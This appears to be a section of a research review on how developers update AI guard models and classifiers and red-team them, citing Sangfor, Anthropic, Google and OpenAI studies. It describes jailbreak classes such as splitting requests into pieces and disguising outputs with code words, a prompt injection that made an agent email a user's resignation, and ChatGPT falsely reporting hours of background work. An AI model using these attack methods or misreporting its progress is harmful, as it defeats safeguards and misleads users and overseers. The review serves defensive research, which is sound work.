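These scores are less reassuring than they seem, because a guard model that flagged all 954 ordinary prompts would get an F1 score of 80.3%, assuming the usual calculation for unsafe prompts. Of those prompts, 640 were unsafe, so its precision would be 67% and its recall 100%. The fully updated models may therefore have been flagging almost everything, which would also explain why they caught every new attack. AdaptiveGuard scored only about five points higher, and its F1 score alone isn't enough to work out how many harmless prompts it blocked.

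The researchers also restarted from the original model for each type of attack, so the 85% doesn't include forgetting that builds up over many types. In a separate experiment, one model learned all ten types in sequence and caught every test attack, but the researchers tested it on each type just after it had learned that type and didn't retest it at the end.

### Six updates to a guard model in use

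Ming and colleagues provide better evidence on repeated updates, because they tested each new version of Sangfor's guard model on all the earlier threats. Staff first confirm a new threat, describe it and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new way to disguise harmful requests, most of the harmless conversations use the same disguise for ordinary requests. If it is a new topic, such as gambling, the harmless conversations cover that topic too, for example by advising against gambling.

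The system keeps every example that the current guard model gets wrong or is unsure about, and a smaller share of the others. It then trains a fresh copy of the base model on everything it has kept so far. It normally releases the new model only if the F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

The table shows F1 scores on the six threats, in the order in which Sangfor dealt with them.

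| Threat | March version | Just before its own update | Just after | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

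The guard model retained almost everything it had learned, and its scores on six general test sets stayed about the same or improved. But earlier updates raised its score on the next threat by only 3 to 11 points before it was trained on that threat. The final version scored between 92 and 97 on published attacks of the three disguised types, although it had not trained on those attacks. Each update seems to have taught it to recognise one type of threat rather than harm in general.

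The updates also reduced false alarms. On role play, the share of harmless prompts flagged fell from 67% to 1.7%, while the share of harmful ones caught stayed at about 97–98%. The false alarm rate depended on the choice of training examples. In a test on gambling, a guard model flagged 8.8% of harmless prompts when trained only on examples that the March version had classified wrongly or with low confidence, compared with 1.5% when the researchers added some easier ones.

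Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on these threats. Its detector flagged none of the examples of the two kinds of misinformation, which read like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard learned nothing about them. On the other four threats, it flagged only 20–60% of the examples, far below the 95.5% in its developers' test. The researchers had built a competing system, but they gave AdaptiveGuard all the examples for those four threats, including the ones it hadn't flagged. Its F1 scores on those threats were still lower than their own system's.

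### The delay between attack and patch

Each of Sangfor's updates took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed on attacks in a language with little training text, partly because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language too.

Those hours don't include the time before anyone noticed the threat. If an attack succeeds equally often every day:

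harmful answers = successes per day × (days to notice + days to patch)

In a hypothetical case, an attack succeeds 20 times a day, and the developer takes ten days to notice it and two more to patch it. The total is 240 harmful answers. Halving the time to patch would prevent 20 of them, but halving the time to notice would prevent 100.

New topics are especially hard to notice, and Sangfor usually learns of them from customers. It also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and staff then decide whether each group is a threat. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that updates its stores of known attacks automatically, for example every week or month, from public datasets and research papers. The defence can add an attack only after someone publishes it, which may be months after people start using it.

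Anthropic has used Rapid Response since 2025 to update the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a target of days to weeks for a patch. According to the company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), adjusting a classifier often takes 1 to 10 days, while fixing a fundamental weakness that an attack exposes may take weeks or months. To notice attacks, Anthropic checks past conversations with slower, more powerful classifiers, pays up to $26,000 for a reported jailbreak, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets. Developers can also search for new attacks before anyone uses them.

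A case from June 2026 gives some idea of the delay. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government restricted access to it after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. On 30 June, Anthropic reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Access resumed on 1 July.

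Those 18 days also included an investigation with the government, so they don't show how long the retraining took. The 99% applies only to the reported technique, and altered versions are usually harder to block. Suspending a model stops an attack immediately, but few developers would do that for every jailbreak. Anthropic considered this one minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws.

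Reporting a jailbreak doesn't guarantee a quick patch. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a researcher's claim that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots, described in July, still worked in December, and that the company had not answered emails about it.

### When the first success is enough

A patch can't undo harm from an answer that someone already has, so Peng and colleagues consider rapid response inadequate by itself where a single answer could cause serious harm. It is better suited to misuse that requires many answers over a long period, or to attackers who try a new jailbreak on minor requests first, which gives the developer a chance to notice.

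Anthropic's 2025 plan depends on a similar assumption. The company expected that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a patch within ten days could cut off much of the help. It acknowledged that someone might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without using the model again.

The assumption is weaker for cybersecurity, where one answer can reveal a serious software flaw. Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, a single severe output can raise the rating even if the technique is unreliable. The lack of a quick fix can also raise it.

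### False refusals and bad data

Patches can gradually make a system refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues' text-pattern method blocks any prompt that matches at least one pattern, so each new pattern can only add refusals. If 40 patches each blocked a different 0.01% of harmless prompts, together they would block 0.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a similar refusal rate, 0.38% on real traffic, along with 23% more computing, limited the practical use of an earlier defence.

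Retraining on all the old and new data can avoid this build-up, as it did at Sangfor, but a developer in a hurry may still block too much. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might also see more false positives as the company refined separate classifiers that limit help with AI development.

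Repairing false refusals can take longer than blocking an attack. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and diverted to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what to allow and retraining the classifier on new examples. This cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate.

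Learning from users' prompts also lets attackers plant misleading examples. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that such examples could make a Rapid Response classifier block harmless prompts or miss jailbreaks. This risk is one reason Sangfor still has staff confirm each new threat.

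## Searching for new failures before attackers use them

A patch starts from an attack that has already worked. Developers can also produce training data earlier, by training an attacking model alongside the model they want to protect, by writing examples from a policy, or by searching real conversations for failures that nobody had listed. All of these methods rely on a model to write or select the examples, so the data may inherit that model's limits.

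### Training an attacker and a target in turns

In the twenty-round experiment with human writers, the data were most useful when researchers kept updating the model that people had to fool. An attack-and-train loop applies the same idea with a language model as the attacker. But automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*.

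Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAS*, built both sides from Llama 3 8B. The attacker had learned from about 16,000 prompts of 14 types, and the target had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. One round has four steps:

1. Show the attacker three example prompts of the same type and have it write five new ones. Repeat this for 5,000 sets of examples.
2. Have the target answer each new prompt five times, which gives 125,000 answers, and have Llama Guard 2 label each answer safe or unsafe.
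3. Train the attacker on pairs of its own prompts, so that it comes to prefer those that drew an unsafe answer.
4. Train the target on about 2,000 pairs of its own answers, so that it comes to prefer the safe answer to each prompt. Mix in ordinary conversations to preserve its general ability.

The random examples keep the attacker's prompts varied, and training the target stops some of the old prompts from working. The table shows how often each version of the attacker succeeded against each version of the target.

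| Attacker | Original target | Target after 1 round | Target after 2 rounds | Target after 3 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After 1 round | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After 3 rounds | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The original attacker's success rate fell from 55% to 3%. But when both sides had trained for the same number of rounds, the attacker succeeded 55%, 59%, 51% and 74% of the time. The target had learned to resist earlier attackers but had become no better at resisting the newest one.

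On attack prompts from outside the loop, the target's failure rate fell from 20.4% to 2.5% for HH-RLHF and from 24.9% to 5.1% for Beaver, another public collection. Most of these prompts didn't work on the target even before it had any safety training, so they are a fairly easy test. Diao and colleagues give no results for the trained target against jailbreaks made by other methods.

The final attacker succeeded against Meta's own safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B only 17.7% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the target trained in the loop. The attacker had practised on the loop-trained target but not on Meta's model, which also refused many harmless requests. Still, three rounds against one automated attacker were probably no substitute for Meta's extensive human red-teaming.

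Training in turns made better use of the data. After three separate rounds, 7.0% of the prompts in the dataset's own test still worked, compared with 26.8% when the researchers trained the original target once on the data from all three rounds. One round of preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons between answers, cut the failure rate from 62.2% to 21.4%, while one round of supervised fine-tuning on the same data brought no improvement.

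It is less clear that the loop prevented repetition. The paper measured how similar the prompts were to one another, with higher scores meaning more alike. Prompts from all four versions of the attacker scored 0.47, while the original attacker's prompts alone scored 0.42, so the later rounds may have made the collection slightly more repetitive.

### Resetting the attacker

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, tackle repetition more directly. Their attacker is Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and the targets have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A round works like this:

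1. The attacker writes prompts, the target answers them, and Llama Guard 2 estimates how likely each answer is to be harmful. The attacker learns from these scores, using a method meant to find many kinds of successful prompt instead of only the best one.
2. The researchers save the prompts that succeed.
3. They instruct the target to refuse every prompt saved so far, then train it on those refusals without the instruction.
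4. They return the attacker to its original state and erase its record of earlier attempts.

In the next round, the old prompts earn almost no reward, so the attacker has to look for different ones. After five rounds, the variety of prompts stopped increasing. The researchers then trained an attacker on everything collected and used 1,024 of its prompts to train the final target. Updating the target along the way added only about 6% to the training time.

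Without these updates, the same kind of attacker tended to find one weakness and keep rewording the same request. In one published set of examples, nearly every prompt asks how to find out where someone lives. Such prompts can look varied when only their wording is measured, so Yun and colleagues also compared the categories of harm they fell into.

Before safety training, the targets resisted an average of 3–18% of attacks from three other trained attackers. After it, the final targets resisted more than 99%. Targets trained on data from the version without updates resisted 72% of the prompts from Active Attacks, while targets trained with Active Attacks resisted 99.8% of the prompts from the version without updates.

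The data also helped much larger models. Prompts collected against the 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the average resistance of Llama 3.3 70B to 99.3%, compared with 70.5% for prompts from the version without updates. This agrees with the reading experiments, in which a weaker model's failures were useful training data for a stronger one.

But all the attackers in these tests started from the same small model, and Llama Guard 2 was the judge in both training and evaluation. Resetting the attacker can make it look for different weaknesses but can't add abilities that the small model lacked.

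The guard model's mistakes also enter the data. One published "attack" asks which tetanus treatment doctors prefer, and another asks about Spain's laws against attacking people. The method trains the target to refuse such questions. Yun and colleagues found no loss of general ability on six standard tests, but those tests don't measure refusals of harmless requests.

### Google's and OpenAI's automated attackers

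Google used a similar approach with a much stronger model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the company used its own automated attackers to generate thousands of successful prompt injections, then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them and finish the user's task.

On 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But when TAP was optimised against Gemini 2.5, it succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario, which used a tool included in the training data, and 94.6% of the time in a calendar scenario, which used a tool the training had left out. TAP had succeeded almost every time in both scenarios against Gemini 2.0. An attack that adds random-looking text almost stopped working, so the training blocked that style of attack much better than it blocked TAP.

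A written warning not to reveal private information helped more in the calendar scenario. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, for example with a doctor.

Google has since made this kind of work routine. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a catalogue of attacks collected from staff, automated attackers, paid outside researchers and public reports. A system writes variants of each attack, and Google uses them to retrain its classifiers and Gemini. Google tests the classifiers on held-out variants, but the same system wrote those, so the tests may miss the same kinds of attack as the training data. The article gives no success rates.

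*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning. The attacker tests draft attacks on a simulated browser agent and reads the agent's private reasoning before trying again. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so a developer's attacker may find a weakness that an equally capable outsider would miss. OpenAI's attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming. In one attack, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent on such attacks and released the new version to all users, but did not publish how often attacks succeed against it.

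*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 as an attacker, using about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. In each exercise, the attacker may change one thing an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a web page. It tests drafts on a defending model, then submits one. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing its task.

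The attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it faced a single defender. So OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses, which forced the attacker to find the weaknesses of the one it faced. In a test with nine defenders, attacks designed for one did not always work on the others.

The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, outperformed people in OpenAI's copy of the prompt-injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). The research paper calls this measure an average attack success rate, so the 13% may describe individual attacks rather than the participants' combined result.

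OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The new model's results depended heavily on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Human attacks from the earlier competition | None succeeded, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | It resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
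| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and tasks left out of training | It resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |

The last row is the most informative. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also left out some datasets and all coding tasks that involved tools. The model was much less reliable on this test than on old human attacks, even allowing for some grading errors, which the paper says affect all the tests.

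Reinforcement learning let GPT-Red find attacks that GPT-5.5 could not find with the same tools, so the loop overcame some of its starting model's limits. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the weaker Gemini attackers found no successful attacks on Gemini 4 Argon, which suggests why overcoming those limits matters. But people at OpenAI still chose the settings, the goals and what an attacker could change. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. GPT-Red also had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks over several turns than on ordinary prompt injections.

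### Examples written from a policy

A developer can also start from a description of what to block. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Constitutional Classifiers, which check the requests Claude receives and the answers it gives. Their "constitution", which is separate from Claude's own, is a set of written rules about what to allow and forbid, mainly concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

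Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial training examples. For instance, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making certain dangerous chemicals. For the café owner, a similar rule might forbid fake reviews but allow asking real customers for feedback. A model could then write thousands of allowed and forbidden requests, with answers, before anyone had tried to break the rule.

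The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. The company offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject, and participants found one.

### How attackers got past the first version

Further red-teaming exposed two classes of attack. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, hides them in a longer text such as code, and asks the model to put them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. The café owner might agree with the chatbot that "sunshine" means good coffee and "a light breeze" means friendly staff. The answer would then look like a weather report to a classifier that couldn't see the agreement.

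These tricks also make a model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one attack that combined both, but only to 49% with another. Attackers may therefore find versions that do less damage to the answers.

The first system used separate classifiers for requests and answers, so neither could assess the two together. Anthropic replaced them with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it and can refer back to the request. A disguised answer is easier to recognise alongside the request that set up the disguise. A request split into pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put them back together.

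The improvement came from giving the classifier more of the conversation to read, not from better examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* explains that the researchers had trained the classifier to read requests, then used it on whole exchanges with no special training for that task. The artificial data had already taught it enough about forbidden topics, but people had to discover that it was given too little context.

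### Cost, refusals and red-teaming compared

Running the exchange classifier on all traffic took 50% more compute than the first version, so Anthropic added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a probe on Claude's activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a text classifier's. The probe was trained on another classifier's labels, but its mistakes differed enough from the text classifier's that the two worked better together than either did alone.

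The table compares the systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would.

| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost relative to the first version | Refusals in real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version, rebuilt for comparison | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
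| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the original.

Most of the reported drop in refusals doesn't depend on the new design. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05% in the final one, but the rebuilt first version's rate was only 0.073%. A different threshold may account for much of the drop.

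The evidence on security is also weaker than the number of attempts suggests. If the final system were no safer than the first version, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Stronger evidence supports judging the request and answer together. The three systems that did so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first version's rate. The researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests, so even this comparison is rough.

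Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The only high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours. On the rebuilt first version, the four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 hours each. The only jailbreak to do so on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Thirty hours of work is a serious obstacle for a casual user but not for a determined group.

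By January 2026, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the reward programme had used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the system with two text classifiers. The paper doesn't report whether they tried the same methods on the final system.

The main advantage of data written from a policy over a collection of past attacks is that it can cover a harmful topic before anyone has misused a model for it. But the rules describe topics better than disguises, and the model that writes the examples will tend to use disguises it knows. Both classes of attack on the first version exploited this kind of gap in coverage. The rules can also be too broad, as Anthropic found when Fable 5 initially blocked almost all biology questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests adding automated red-teaming and examples that look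 more like real traffic, so its researchers evidently don't consider the policy enough by itself.

### Looking for unlisted failures in real conversations

A policy can only forbid failures its writers think of, so OpenAI searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs of others. To produce the reports of misbehaviour that Sheahan describes, a reasoning model looks for conversations in which the user becomes more upset or frustrated, then considers whether ChatGPT did anything to cause it. It explains the problem and quotes evidence, and models then group similar cases to reveal patterns.

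Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behaviour. In one, ChatGPT promised to work on something in the background and reported progress for hours, though it couldn't work in the background. In another, the user's request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted whole rows. In a third, it ended almost every message with the same offer to do more. No single message was a serious fault, so a test that looked at one answer at a time would probably have missed the pattern.

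OpenAI checked the method against known differences between its models. For example, the judges found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but had a less friendly tone, which matched public complaints. This supports the method's accuracy, but known differences are easier to find than a failure nobody has described. On a separate test with expert labels, GPT-5 was a better judge than the older models o3 and o1.

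The findings can reveal gaps in the Model Spec or existing research, prompt further safety work, and help staff decide what to escalate. Sheahan doesn't describe a training step. To turn a finding into training data, a developer could expand it into many examples, as Sangfor does with new threats, and include similar but harmless cases, such as ones where the user wants whole rows deleted.

The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. This restriction protects privacy, but the search misses any failures in the conversations of people who opt out. Those people may use ChatGPT for different and more sensitive things.

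Searching by mood leaves out even more. Suppose one conversation in ten turns sour, and those are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation. Only 18% of the conversations with violations would then be sour, and the other 82% would involve users who seemed content.

Some of the most important failures probably belong to that group. A user who enjoys flattery won't complain about it, and a user whose jailbreak works has no reason to complain. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search found it only because the user seemed distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. An agent that works alone for hours may have no user to react.

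This source comes closest to avoiding the limits of older models, because the failures come from current models in real use and users supply situations that no tester had to imagine. But the judge still has to detect that an answer was wrong, and a judge that makes the same error as the model it checks may attribute the user's frustration to something else.
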